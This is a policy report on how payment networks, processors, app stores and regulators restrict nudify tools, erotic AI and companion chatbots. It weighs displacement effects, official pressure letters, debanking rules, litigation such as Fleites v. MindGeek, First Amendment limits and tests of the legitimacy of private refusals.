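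Cryptocurrency needs no bank's approval, but it is harder for customers to use. McCoy and colleagues noted that some counterfeit-software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin after losing card payments and that, by all accounts, this failed. In their earlier study of a large online pharmacy, more than 95 percent of revenue came through card networks. People can buy cryptocurrency more easily now than in 2012, but they still have to open an account, pass an identity check and make a payment that nobody will reverse if the seller cheats them. Embarrassment may lead some customers to prefer cryptocurrency, because the payment doesn't appear on a shared card statement.

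The best recent comparison is Civitai, which lost about half its buyers after it could no longer take card payments, though its new content rules may explain part of the drop. The number of buyers also doesn't measure use, because Civitai's models remained free to download and someone who stopped paying could go on making pictures at home.

Someone who already owns a good gaming computer can run an open-weight model at home for the cost of electricity. Buying a $600 graphics card costs as much as five years of a $9.99 monthly subscription. The larger obstacle is probably effort, since home users have to choose and install the software themselves, while an app takes one tap. Text is easier than pictures because a small language model can run on an ordinary laptop, though it will usually write worse and forget more than the model behind a paid companion.

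People can get output from AI models run on home computers without learning to use the software themselves. Most of the threads that researchers sampled on 4chan's adult-request board opened with a request for a sexual deepfake, and one person with a capable computer can fill such requests for dozens of people who don't have one. Counting only new users of the software would therefore underestimate displacement.

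Nobody has tracked where customers go after an AI product is refused service. Evidence from other markets suggests that each step added to reaching a product loses some people. Committed users and people who make images for others tolerate the extra steps. Casual users, teenagers without a payment card and people acting on momentary spite are more likely to give up. This last claim is an inference from how much trouble the alternatives involve, not a direct measurement. If it is right, the people deterred from using nudify tools may include many of the pupils who target classmates.

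### What refusal achieves for each product

Refusing service has the best chance of reducing harm when it targets nudify tools. Each prevented image spares a real person, and even a net reduction of 12 percent would be worthwhile, since adults lose almost nothing of value when a tool made for undressing strangers disappears. The audits suggest that stores remove only some of these apps, mostly after someone gives them a list, and the hidden networks show that operators plan for removal. Suppliers would have to act together, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue concluded, and keep acting. A site that loses its store listing, advertisements, login button and card payments in the same month has fewer ways to reach casual users than one that loses them a year apart.

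For general photo and video editors, demanding better filters may do more good than removal. Removing DreamFace would inconvenience millions of people who want a talking avatar, and they would move to another editor with unknown safeguards. If the store made it refuse nudity instead, they could stay. The January and April tests suggest that this works at least against plain requests. The bikini pictures it still produces are a shortcoming, because a woman who never agreed to one may find it humiliating whether or not the store's definition covers it.

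A fall in the supply of erotic images of fictional adults does not in itself reduce harm. People who believe such material encourages violence would disagree, though the evidence NCOSE cites does not settle the matter. Refusal could protect children if it pushed sellers towards proper age checks, but it could equally move them to sites that check nothing. Most lawful sellers can find a specialist payment processor, and their customers can find the models, so the likely outcome is fewer, larger sellers and a good deal of unpaid use at home.

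For erotic text and romantic companions, the formula leaves out what users lose. A customer can switch image generators with little loss, but a companion has months of shared conversation and a familiar manner. Replika's users in 2023 had dozens of other chatbots available, and many still grieved. Displacement may therefore be lower for companions than for other products, and a high net reduction would mainly mean that more adults had lost something they valued. The argument for restricting these products rests on risks to minors and vulnerable adults, which a blanket refusal addresses only by cutting off everyone.

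Refusal also changes the products that survive. If a company switches to cryptocurrency alone, no acquirer enforces the card networks' rules on complaints and removals. A customer who moves from a rented closed model to one on a home computer no longer has the supplier's monitoring, its filter against sexual images of children or any response to talk of suicide. Some sellers will keep taking cards under a false description, as the drug sellers did, and the networks will then know less about where their payments go than before the refusal.

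Sites that are refused service also tend to lose moderators. A site that has lost half its paying customers has less money for staff to review uploads, and one that has moved abroad has less reason to respond to the police. Sellers who accepted the rules can suffer most. An itch.io developer whose lawful game disappeared from search in July 2025 lost sales immediately, while an operator running dozens of nudify apps had others ready to replace any that were removed.

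## What do governments require, encourage or forbid intermediaries to do?

In an August 2025 letter, State Attorneys General (2025) asked Visa, Mastercard and PayPal to cut off sellers of deepfake tools. Seven months later, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, wrote to warn the same companies against cutting off law-abiding customers. A company can follow both letters, because the attorneys general were concerned with nonconsensual imagery and the chairman was mainly concerned with customers losing service over their political or religious views. Neither letter deals with lawful erotic AI.

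Much of the official pressure on intermediaries is informal in this way. Statutes place duties on app stores, websites and chatbot companies but rarely on payment companies. No federal measure requires an American bank, processor or card network to accept a lawful adult seller.

### Requests to cut sellers off

The attorneys general of 44 states and three territories signed the August letter, which also went to American Express, Google and Apple. They asked each company to describe how it finds and removes sellers of nonconsensual deepfakes, and to commit to doing more. They wanted the companies to look for such sellers instead of waiting for complaints, since the sellers display payment logos on their pages. They named no law the companies might have broken, set no deadline, and began by stating their respect for the companies' First Amendment rights.

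The attorneys general cited examples that went further than their request. They cited Mastercard's withdrawal from Pornhub as a precedent and a report on Civitai's loss of card payments as welcome recent action. By Civitai's account, its processor objected to sexual AI content in general, much of which showed invented adults. A compliance officer who read the footnotes could conclude that the attorneys general approved of cutting off a whole site because of some of its content.

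App stores have faced similar requests. In January 2026, three senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok. On 1 April, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wrote to Apple's chief executive to ask how many staff look for nudify apps, how many such apps Apple had found by itself and how many used Apple's login system (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026). He asked for answers by 1 May to help him consider legislation.

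In May, 55 civil society groups led by UltraViolet Action asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both stores. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed, complained that leading technology and finance firms had ignored the attorneys general's earlier requests. Two months later, San Francisco's city attorney sent his cease-and-desist letters to both companies.

### What the statutes require

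Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required websites and apps that carry users' content to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The FTC enforces this requirement, which does not apply to card networks because they carry no users' content. The act also does not ban selling nudify tools, so a payment processor that drops an American seller of one is usually enforcing private rules.

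Britain and the European Union have moved to ban some of the tools themselves. In January 2026 the British government said that its Crime and Policing Bill would make it an offence to supply software designed to make nonconsensual intimate images. In May, EU legislators agreed that, from December 2026, the AI Act will prohibit AI systems that make such images or sexual images of children. A ban on supply probably matters more to a payment company than any letter, because Visa and Mastercard already forbid illegal sales. Where the tool is illegal, an acquirer no longer has to guess whether it might damage the brand.

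Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers and search engines to stop serving a website that breaks the act. Ofcom can also ask the court to make internet providers or app stores block access to the site. Card networks, by contrast, can bar a seller without going to court.

App stores have more direct duties, mostly about age. In March 2025 Utah passed the first American law requiring app stores to establish the age of each account holder and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Texas and Louisiana followed with similar laws. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect, comparing it to a rule that bookshops must check every customer's age at the door. Texas appealed. Under California's lighter scheme, which starts in January 2027, whoever sets up a phone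 states the user's age, and the operating system passes an age bracket on to apps.

Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required app stores to check that customers are adults before supplying 18+ apps. The codes also require chatbot operators to keep sexual material from children. Brazil's digital statute for children, which took effect the same month, also makes stores responsible for age checks. Apple announced that it would block 18+ downloads in both countries until it had confirmed that the customer was an adult. Apple now rates romantic companions 18+, so Australians must in effect prove they are adults to install one from its store, even though the codes mainly concern explicit and harmful material.

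Companion laws place their duties on the company that runs the chatbot. Besides its rule on users who express suicidal thoughts, New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder at least every three hours of continued use that the companion is not human. California's law, in force since January 2026, adds protections for users whom the operator knows to be minors, including measures against sexually explicit images, and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks for everyone. Neither state law requires anything of payment companies or app stores, but an operator that ignores these laws is running an unlawful service, which gives its payment processor an easy reason to drop it.

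### Reputation risk and the pressure to serve

Bank supervisors have also influenced who gets an account. Reputation risk is the danger that public disapproval of a bank's customers or conduct will harm the bank. In 1995, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made it one of nine risk categories for its examiners to assess. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, added reputation risk to its manuals in the 1990s.

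In 2013 the Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that handled payments for fraudulent sellers, and sent subpoenas to more than 50 banks and processors. Prosecutors argued that a bank that ignored signs of fraud, such as a high rate of returned payments, shared responsibility for it. The FDIC had published a list of seller types that it associated with high risk, which included pornography, escort services, payday lending and gun sales as well as Ponzi schemes. Banks could easily read the list as advice to avoid lawful trades, and the FDIC withdrew it in 2014. Several porn performers said that year that Chase had closed their accounts, but nobody established that the operation was the reason. The Justice Department told Congress in 2017 that the operation was over.

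President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, describes Operation Choke Point as a systemic effort to push banks away from lawful industries. It directs regulators to stop using reputation risk and to look for banks that have refused customers over their politics, religion or lawful business.

The OCC and FDIC put the first instruction into a rule, which was published in the Federal Register (2026) in April and took effect on 9 June. Examiners may no longer criticise a bank over reputation risk, even informally. They also may not encourage a bank to drop a customer because of constitutionally protected speech, or solely because the customer's lawful business is politically disfavoured. The agencies found no evidence that reputation alone, without a financial or operational problem, had ever been the main cause of a bank's troubles.

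Examiners are therefore not allowed to suggest that a bank close an erotic chatbot's account because the product is distasteful. They may still raise concerns about fraud, payment disputes or money laundering, provided that these are not a pretext. The protection for speech is also less certain for a chatbot than for a film, because courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech.

More important, the rule binds only the two agencies, and FDIC (2026) guidance confirms that it imposes no obligations on banks. Some commenters had asked the agencies to stop banks from dropping customers on their own initiative, or to require banks to explain why they did so. One warned of an "economic heckler's veto" by powerful customers or investors, which resembles what campaigners achieved with Steam. The agencies replied that the rule did not cover private decisions. The Federal Reserve stopped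 examining for reputation risk in June 2025, but its *Regulatory Developments* still described the Federal Reserve's own rule as a proposal in mid-2026.

The rule does not apply to the card networks either. Mastercard can still ban any payment that it thinks may damage its goodwill, and acquirers must still comply. Regulators have removed reputation risk from bank examinations, but it remains in the private contracts that determine whether an adult seller can take cards.

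### What the Comptroller found

The second instruction led to a review of the nine largest national banks. In its preliminary findings, OCC (2025) listed nine sectors that banks had restricted between 2020 and 2023, including adult entertainment. Parts of some banks had strictly restricted services to sellers of adult media and other sexual products, or sent them for extra review. One bank said it restricted activities that, "while not illegal, are contrary to [the bank's] values," though its restrictions were not specifically about adult businesses.

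The OCC's finding confirms that adult businesses faced special treatment, but it does not show how many lost accounts. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, called the findings a "nothing burger" in a post that Banking Dive quoted. He said that the OCC had found extra review but no refusals, and that the banks' conduct was entirely legal. The document identified no refused customer, but it did describe strict restrictions in the adult sector as well as extra review.

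The OCC's full report followed in October 2026, after a review of nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. According to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), the nine largest national banks all had policies that "may have led to" refusals or limits on service. The Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, went further and called the report irrefutable evidence of discrimination. Experts interviewed in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives in the report and maintained that reputation risk is real.

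The October announcement lists oil, coal, guns, detention facilities, tobacco and digital assets as restricted sectors, but not adult entertainment. The list only gives examples, so the omission does not mean the OCC changed its position, though it does suggest that adult businesses are a low priority. Gould said he was considering further changes to how the OCC supervises the largest banks because he doubted the banks' own reforms would be enough.

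### The FTC's warning

On 26 March 2026 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to the chief executives of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. He warned that refusing service in a way that contradicts a company's terms, or what customers can reasonably expect, might break the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices and lead to an investigation and enforcement. *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry* (Phillips, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) describes the letters as a meaningful expansion of the government's campaign, because the bank regulators' rule largely doesn't cover these companies.

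He objected to people losing their livelihoods because they had angered "overzealous activists" or foreign governments, among others. That description might fit developers who lost sales on Steam and itch.io after an Australian campaign, but his legal theory offers them little help. Stripe's terms openly exclude content made for sexual gratification, so a seller of explicit AI has no reasonable expectation of service. A seller would have a better argument if a processor knowingly accepted its lawful adult business and then dropped it in breach of the contract.

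The FTC's claim that discrimination counts as an unfair practice may also fail in court. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, notes that no court has tested the claim and that another federal agency lost in court with a similar one. The blog says the FTC's letters mention publicly reported cases at PayPal and Stripe, but Payments Dive, a trade news site, reports that the FTC did not cite any specific infractions by the companies.

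None of these federal measures gives an adult seller a right to an account. Florida law comes closer, because it lets financial institutions refuse customers only on the basis of impartial, measurable risk, even when the refusal relates to the customer's line of business. Federal law may override it for national banks, and an adult seller would still need the card networks' approval. The Fair Access to Banking Act, a bill in Congress, would apply a similar principle to large banks and card networks nationwide.

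### Fleites v. MindGeek

Liability for past payments pushes in the opposite direction. Serena Fleites sued MindGeek, then Pornhub's owner, together with Visa and others in June 2021. She says that a boyfriend coerced her into sending him nude videos in her early teens and put them on Pornhub without her knowledge. Another 33 plaintiffs joined her as Jane Does. They allege that Visa knew Pornhub was earning money from sexual videos of children and kept processing the site's payments because Visa profited too.

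The federal trafficking law lets victims sue the trafficker and anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that the person knew, or should have known, involved trafficking. It is hard to determine when a payment company's ordinary service amounts to taking part.

Two judges have answered it in different ways as the complaint changed:

- **July 2022:** Judge Cormac Carney kept Visa in the case. Vice quotes his reasoning that harm to victims was "entirely foreseeable" if Visa knowingly let its network serve that purpose. He also found no basis for claiming that Visa had directly taken part in trafficking. Soon afterwards Visa and Mastercard suspended card payments at MindGeek's advertising business.
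- **September 2025:** Judge Wesley Hsu, who had taken over the case, dismissed every claim against Visa, according to Buchalter's *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025), a law firm's summary. The plaintiffs then filed a new version of their complaint.
- **July 2026:** Hsu allowed the main federal claim, conspiracy to violate the trafficking law, and a claim under California's unfair competition law. He dismissed a separate civil conspiracy claim for good, Payments Dive reported.

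The new complaint succeeded because it alleged an agreement. The plaintiffs claimed that Visa and its member banks suggested changing words and descriptions associated with illegal videos to make the material less visible, and lifted payment restrictions despite signs of trafficking. Hsu concluded that Visa "provided business advice to that merchant on how it might avoid regulatory scrutiny," according to Riverfront Times. In a separate ruling the same day, he dismissed the claims against hedge funds that had lent money to MindGeek, according to Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn*.

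At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. The plaintiffs have not proved that any such agreement existed. But on 22 July Hsu rejected Visa's request to penalise the plaintiffs' lawyers for making allegations that Visa called baseless. Visa faces 14 related cases. Pornhub's companies have agreed to pay $120 million to settle class claims in California and Alabama, and a judge has given the deal preliminary approval, according to Law360's *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod For $120M Child Content Class Deal*.

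The ruling could make payment companies less willing to help a questionable seller improve. Advising a seller to delete illegal material is very different from advising it to hide the material, but compliance reviewers often begin by objecting to titles, tags and search terms, and a plaintiff could later describe those messages as help with concealment. If Visa loses the case, acquirers may prefer to drop sellers of user-made sexual AI rather than work through corrections with them, because closing an account leaves fewer messages for a plaintiff to use.

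The case is a less direct threat over nudify tools, because trafficking law concerns commercial sex acts and a fake nude that a pupil makes of a classmate may not involve one. Victims would probably have to rely on other laws against the tool's suppliers. The attorneys general's letter could help them, because a company that has received a detailed warning will find it harder to deny knowing that such sellers used its services.

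### When official pressure breaks the Constitution

The First Amendment limits governments, not companies, so the seller of a lawful erotic chatbot has no constitutional claim if Visa chooses to drop it. That changes if an official forces Visa to do so, because officials may not use an intermediary to suppress speech that the Constitution forbids them to suppress directly. The Supreme Court established this in 1963, when it ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions.

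Backpage v. Dart applied the principle to card payments. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had sued Craigslist over its sex ads in 2009 and lost. On 29 June 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard, telling them to "cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards on sites like Backpage. He cited the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name a contact within a week. Both networks stopped serving Backpage within days. Backpage sued, and in November the federal appeals court in Chicago ordered Dart to stop threatening the networks.

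Judge Richard Posner wrote that Sheriff Dart could have criticised Backpage as strongly as he liked, but had instead used his office to threaten Visa and Mastercard with legal trouble. It did not matter that a county sheriff had little power to prosecute Visa, and the court was not persuaded by Visa's statement that it had not felt threatened. Posner also noted that not all of the site's adult ads were illegal, so cutting off its income suppressed lawful speech as well. The ruling barred Dart from threatening the companies but did not require them to resume service, and neither did.

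In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that an official may try to persuade a company, but may not threaten it with state power in order to punish or suppress someone else's speech. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator at the time of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. The National Rifle Association alleged that she told executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent banks and insurers guidance urging them to consider the reputation risk of dealing with the NRA. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

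To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts mainly consider the wording and tone of the message, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Context also matters, so a polite letter from a regulator with an open investigation can be more coercive than an angry one from a politician.

Operation Choke Point probably involved enough official power to meet this test, since a bank can hardly ignore its supervisor. But no court ruled it unconstitutional. Payday lenders sued, and the FDIC settled in 2019, acknowledging that some employees had departed from its policies. The lenders also had a weaker First Amendment claim than a seller of sexual fiction would have, because a loan is not speech. Bank examinations are confidential, so a customer who loses an account may never learn what an examiner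 said.

| Letter | Sender's power over the company | Stated consequence | What it targeted | Likely result under the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff Dart to card networks, 2015 | Little direct power | Mention of money-laundering law | A site with lawful and illegal ads | Unconstitutional, as the court held |
| Attorneys general to payment companies, 2025 | Can sue under state law | None | Nonconsensual deepfakes | Probably lawful |
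| Senators to Apple and Google, January 2026 | None individually | No formal sanction | All of X and Grok | Probably lawful |
| FTC chairman to payment companies, 2026 | Can investigate and sue | Investigation and enforcement | Refusals of service | Statutory authority is the main issue |
| Senator Ossoff to Apple, April 2026 | None individually | Possible legislation | Nudify apps | Lawful |
| San Francisco's city attorney to Apple and Google, July 2026 | Can sue | Legal action, implied by the form of the letter | 13 apps | Probably lawful if the apps break the law |

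These conclusions are an interpretation of the cases, because no court has ruled on the recent letters. The attorneys general had real power over the companies, and "complicity" is a strong word for a law enforcement official to use. But they made requests, mentioned no penalty and addressed only images that have little or no constitutional protection. Their legal position would be much weaker if a later letter set a deadline, cited a criminal statute and asked for the removal of erotic AI in general.

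The January senators asked for more than Ossoff did, because X carries the lawful speech of millions of people, but they had no power to punish Apple or Google by themselves. In 2023 the federal appeals court in San Francisco considered a similar letter, in which Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Amazon to stop promoting a book about Covid-19. The court found no unlawful threat, partly because a single senator cannot impose a penalty.

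Ferguson made the most explicit threat in the recent letters, but he threatened companies for refusing customers, so he wasn't suppressing the customers' speech. A payment company could object that he was forcing it to support views it disliked. That argument is hard for a business to make when it moves money for almost everyone and says, as Visa does, that it makes no moral judgments. A court would more likely ask whether Congress gave the FTC this power.

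A seller who sues over official pressure must also prove that it caused the refusal. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users could not sue federal officials over the removal of their posts because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible. An erotic chatbot company would have the same problem. Its processor probably had a rule against explicit content before any official wrote a letter, and the networks' contracts give the processor several other reasons to refuse. Backpage had much better evidence than most sellers will have, because the official demand named it and two networks stopped serving it within days.

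## Is it legitimate for private intermediaries to decide?

A payment company or app store can refuse a seller legally but unfairly. During the Steam dispute, Mastercard described its network's standards as "based on the rule of law". That phrase normally means that government officials must act under published rules, apply them equally and answer to an independent judge. Shops aren't generally held to those requirements, and much of the argument over intermediaries is about whether a card network is more like a shop or a government.

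### The case for private control

Defenders argue that businesses should be free to choose their partners. A bookshop need not stock erotica, so Stripe should not need a special reason to turn away an erotic chatbot. But the law has often limited this freedom for companies that customers could not avoid. Railways and telephone companies had to serve everyone on similar terms because, for example, a farmer beside a single railway line had no other way to sell grain. A writer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that the largest platforms now hold powers that traditionally belonged to public authorities. Defenders can reply that the card networks accept adult sellers, at a higher price, and that most refusals come from processors, which have competitors. This is a good defence of Stripe but not of Mastercard, because when Mastercard bars a theme, every processor on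 its network must bar it too.

A second argument is that companies share responsibility for sales that earn them money. Visa charges extra on each adult payment, so it cannot easily claim to be a bystander. Critics answer that an electricity company also earns money from criminals who pay their bills, and nobody wants it to inspect customers' homes. But payment companies have more knowledge and control, because an acquirer has to examine an adult seller's business before registering it, and the network can order the acquirer to drop the seller. Suzor (2016), *Digital constitutionalism*, describes terms of service that give online platforms complete discretion over users while denying responsibility for what those users do. A company that claims such discretion should accept some of the responsibility. However, this argument only justifies refusing sales that wrong somebody, so it gives little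 reason to refuse a love scene between two invented adults.

A better argument for letting private intermediaries decide is that they can act faster than courts. In 2021 Serena Fleites sued over videos of her on Pornhub, and five years later the court was still deciding which claims against Visa could proceed. The card networks cut off Pornhub within six days of a newspaper article. Opponents object that companies act this fast by skipping the work a court does, such as hearing the other side and separating lawful videos from criminal ones. The networks had also ignored campaigners for months, so victims got quick relief only after the press took an interest. Defenders can answer that courts also grant temporary orders before hearing the full case when harm is urgent. The comparison is fair, but a temporary order comes with a hearing date, which a payment refusal usually lacks.

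Finally, public law is slow. DeepNude appeared in 2019, and the European Union's ban on such systems applies only from December 2026. If companies had waited for legislators, they would have served nudify sellers for seven years. Yet a gap in the law is sometimes deliberate. American courts have chosen to protect erotic fiction, and a company that bans it overrides that choice. Looking at what legislators do when they take up the question helps distinguish a delay from a deliberate choice. Britain and the European Union have both moved against nudify tools. Neither has made a comparable move against ordinary erotic fiction, although the British government decided in 2025 to outlaw pornography that shows strangulation.

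### The case against

The fullest statement of the opposing case is a complaint about Mastercard's 2021 rules for adult sites. The American Civil Liberties Union and 22 other groups sent it to the Federal Trade Commission in August 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *Mastercard's Web Porn Rules Are Unfair, Civil Rights Group Says*, 2023).

The case against letting private intermediaries decide rests mainly on market concentration. The ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) puts Visa and Mastercard's joint share of the international card market at 90 percent, so a site that wants to survive has to follow both companies' rules. Natasha Tusikov, who wrote *Chokepoints*, calls payment companies' bans on sexual goods and services a form of sexual censorship that leaves people with few and often expensive alternatives, according to the University of Essex (2023). One objection is that the products remain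 on sale, since Civitai's adult site still operates and specialist processors still accept erotic chatbots. Critics can reply that a partial restriction can still do damage, as Civitai lost about half its buyers. The registration fees are also a minor expense for a company with thousands of subscribers but close to prohibitive for a hobbyist.

The complaint also criticizes the rules as vague. Mastercard forbids sites from offering illegal content or even "purport[ing] to" offer it, and the ACLU says sites read this as a ban on anything that looks illegal. The clip site iWantClips told performers that its automated filter was mistaking decks of cards, hand signs and kitchen knives for weapons. It also flagged videos with mirrors because it counted the reflection as a second, unidentified performer. The ACLU points out that a film poster of a vampire seducing a young woman is ordinary in a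 cinema but might break the rules on an adult site. Some rules are also secret. Mastercard reportedly sent sites unpublished compliance advice, and the OCC found that large banks had nonpublic policies on whole industries.

Companies have a reason to be vague, since dishonest sellers can use an exact rule to work out how to get around it. Legislators have the same problem with fraud, so they write broad laws, which courts then interpret in published decisions. A card network could do something similar by publishing anonymised decisions while keeping its detection methods secret.

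The complaint's third charge is that performers have no clear way to appeal. In a statement to Congress, the Free Speech Coalition (2025), the adult industry's American trade association, quoted a performer called Maeve, whose bank closed her checking account in 2022. Staff told her that they would not give a reason and that there was no appeals process. But Apple hears appeals, and a seller can ask its acquirer to argue for it. American law forbids banks to tell a customer that they have reported a transaction as suspicious. That can explain only some refusals to give a reason, and an independent reviewer who was also bound to secrecy could check those cases.

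Critics also say that a few complainants can suppress lawful speech, citing Collective Shout's campaign over Steam. But complaining to a company is also free speech, and a small group of complainants can be right. The campaigners against Pornhub were right about some of its videos long before the networks responded. The main problem is that companies hear only one side. The ACLU says that Mastercard did not consult sex workers when it wrote its 2021 rules. *Sex workers, online platforms, and deplatforming* (Majic and Ditmore, 2026) found that losing accounts often led sex workers to share legal information and calls to action, despite the risk of losing more accounts. They had no formal place to bring their arguments.

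### What account closures cost performers

The ACLU asked the FTC to treat Mastercard's rules as an unfair business practice. Under American consumer law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The ACLU argued that performers count as consumers because they pay for payment services, that they cannot avoid Mastercard, and that Mastercard has published no evidence that its rules reduce abuse. It also pointed to a conflict of interest, because Mastercard sells the kind of identity checks that its rules push sites to buy.

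The evidence of harm came mainly from Valerie Webber, a health researcher who had worked in the adult industry for decades. From November 2021 to January 2022 she surveyed performers online about the new rules. Ninety percent reported at least one bad effect, such as a flagged account, deleted work or interrupted payments, and 49 percent reported four to six. Seventy-eight percent said the rules had affected their ability to make ends meet. VICE's *Sex Workers Detail the Financial Damages of Mastercard's Discrimination* adds that 75 percent saw sales fall, more than half lost at least half their income, and one respondent could not heat the house that winter.

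The survey can't show how much of this loss Mastercard caused. It had only 105 respondents according to the complaint, or 117 according to VICE, and no comparison group. The respondents were volunteers, and people with bad experiences were more likely to answer. OnlyFans had also frightened off customers that August by announcing its ban on explicit content, and one respondent said that half her subscribers left because of it. The ACLU presented that ban as a reaction to Mastercard's rules, but the founder of OnlyFans had denied this.

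The FTC has announced no action on the complaint. In May 2025 the Woodhull Freedom Foundation (2025), a sexual-rights group that had signed it, sent the agency more survey evidence. The chairman's 2026 letters to payment companies relied on the same law as the ACLU, but PC Gamer concluded in *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* that he was not coming to help game developers.

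Later surveys covered more people:

| Survey | Respondents | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Webber, 2021–22 | 105 or 117 online performers | 90% reported harm from Mastercard's rules |
| Free Speech Coalition, 2022–23 | 600 people who earned money in the adult industry | 63% had lost an account with a bank or other financial company |
| Survey that Woodhull sent to the FTC, 2023 | 440 American sex workers | 78% had lost access to some kind of platform; about 17% had lost a payment processor |

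The Free Speech Coalition's *Survey of Financial Discrimination Against Workers in the Adult Entertainment Industry* also covered the previous 12 months, a better guide to current practice than a lifetime figure. In that year, 36 percent of the adult businesses surveyed lost a bank account and 45 percent lost an account with a payment app. The coalition campaigns on this issue, so the survey may have attracted respondents who shared its concerns.

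The third survey has the most careful method, because the researchers removed thousands of suspected fraudulent responses. Of the 52 people who had lost a payment account and answered a question about their balance, 36 said the company kept the money, and only 14 of those 36 had recovered it. The survey included people who sell sex in person, which is illegal in most of the United States, so some of these companies were refusing illegal business.

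British evidence is similar. In *Payment Rejected*, Herrmann and Redman found that banks had refused sex workers business accounts, overdrafts and loans. In the United States, the well-known performers Alix Lynx and Cherie DeVille said in 2026 that they had lost their bank accounts, after the federal government had told regulators to stop such closures. According to the Free Speech Coalition's *Adult Creators Continue to Experience Debanking*, Chase gave Lynx no specific reason, and Bank of America denied that DeVille's profession was the cause.

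An erotic chatbot has no performers, so these surveys are only indirect evidence about AI. They show how losing an account affects people who live on the income from it. Independent developers and artists can be in the same position, as itch.io's sellers were, but a company with investors can usually absorb the loss or find another processor.

### What inaction costs the people in the images

People on the other side of the argument also live with the consequences. Holly Jacobs founded the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American charity, after intimate pictures of her appeared online without her consent. Of the 361 victims who answered an early survey by the charity, 93 percent reported significant emotional distress and 51 percent had had suicidal thoughts. These respondents were volunteers too, so the figures need the same caution as Webber's. Thorn, a child-protection group, surveyed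 a better sample of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and one in 17 said that somebody had made a deepfake nude of them.

One victim, Elliston Berry, was 14 when a boy at her Texas school made fake nudes of her and her friends in 2023. The pictures stayed on Snapchat for months, despite her mother's requests, until Senator Ted Cruz intervened. Her case supports the demand for faster relief, but it also shows that a private company can be as slow as a court when no rule requires it to respond.

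Victims of fake nudes have less standing in the payment chain than any seller. They have no contract with the tool's maker, its payment processor or the card network, and no appeal if they complain and a company does nothing. Any fair procedure would therefore have to let people challenge a company's failure to act as well as its refusal to serve a seller.

Performers and victims are often the same people. *Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (Hamilton, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2024) treats the theft of intimate pictures and the loss of payment accounts as parts of one safety problem. In one of its composite cases, which draw on research and real experience, a single mother almost misses the rent because a payment app has frozen her earnings. In another, strangers copy photos from a sex worker's advertisements, which could endanger the worker's family in their home country,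 where being queer is a crime.

Fairwork (2025), a research project at Oxford, surveyed 79 sex workers and interviewed 34 on four platforms, including OnlyFans. According to Ofcom's *Readout* (2025), the problems it found included stalking, theft of content and doxing (the publication of someone's private details). Making it easier to remove stolen pictures would protect these workers, but closing their accounts would reduce their income without making them safer.

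Survivors' groups disagree about how far companies should go, so the dispute isn't simply between survivors and defenders of sexual speech. Many of these groups want app stores and payment firms to search for nudify tools without waiting for complaints. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative welcomed the criminal penalties in the Take It Down Act but warned that people could abuse its removal procedure, possibly hurting victims as well as lawful speakers.

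### Five tests of legitimacy

Suzor proposes judging private power by the values of the rule of law. The terms of the 15 large social networks he examined all gave the company broad discretion over accounts, and none set up a formal internal procedure for disputes. He doesn't think companies should meet the same standards as states, and he accepts that a community may choose its members. But he thinks a company should at least follow its own rules when it shuts someone out.

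The following tests adapt his list to intermediaries:

1. **Legal basis.** The company acts under a rule that it published in advance, and the rule protects an interest that the law also recognises.
2. **Clarity.** A seller can tell beforehand what the rule forbids.
3. **Equal treatment.** Similar products get similar treatment, whoever sells them.
4. **Reasons and appeal.** The company identifies the problem, and someone who did not make the decision can review it.
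5. **Proportion.** The harm prevented justifies what lawful users lose, and no milder measure would work nearly as well.

The first four follow Suzor fairly closely. The fifth replaces his broader concern for human rights with the question that human rights courts ask about restrictions on those rights. He also asks for meaningful consent, including a real chance to leave without losing one's work and contacts. This report counts that chance towards proportion, because a refusal does less harm when the seller can go elsewhere.

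A ban on nudify tools has a firm legal basis, since American law punishes publishing the pictures they make and some governments have moved to outlaw the tools themselves. Apple clarified its rules in October 2026, but it is still uncertain how they apply to bikini pictures and general photo editors.

The ban's enforcement is much harder to justify than the ban itself. xAI got several chances to fix Grok, while some small developers say Apple closed their accounts with hardly any explanation. The ban restricts lawful users so little that it is clearly proportionate, unless it extends to harmless material, as when Civitai deleted ordinary portraits of actors.

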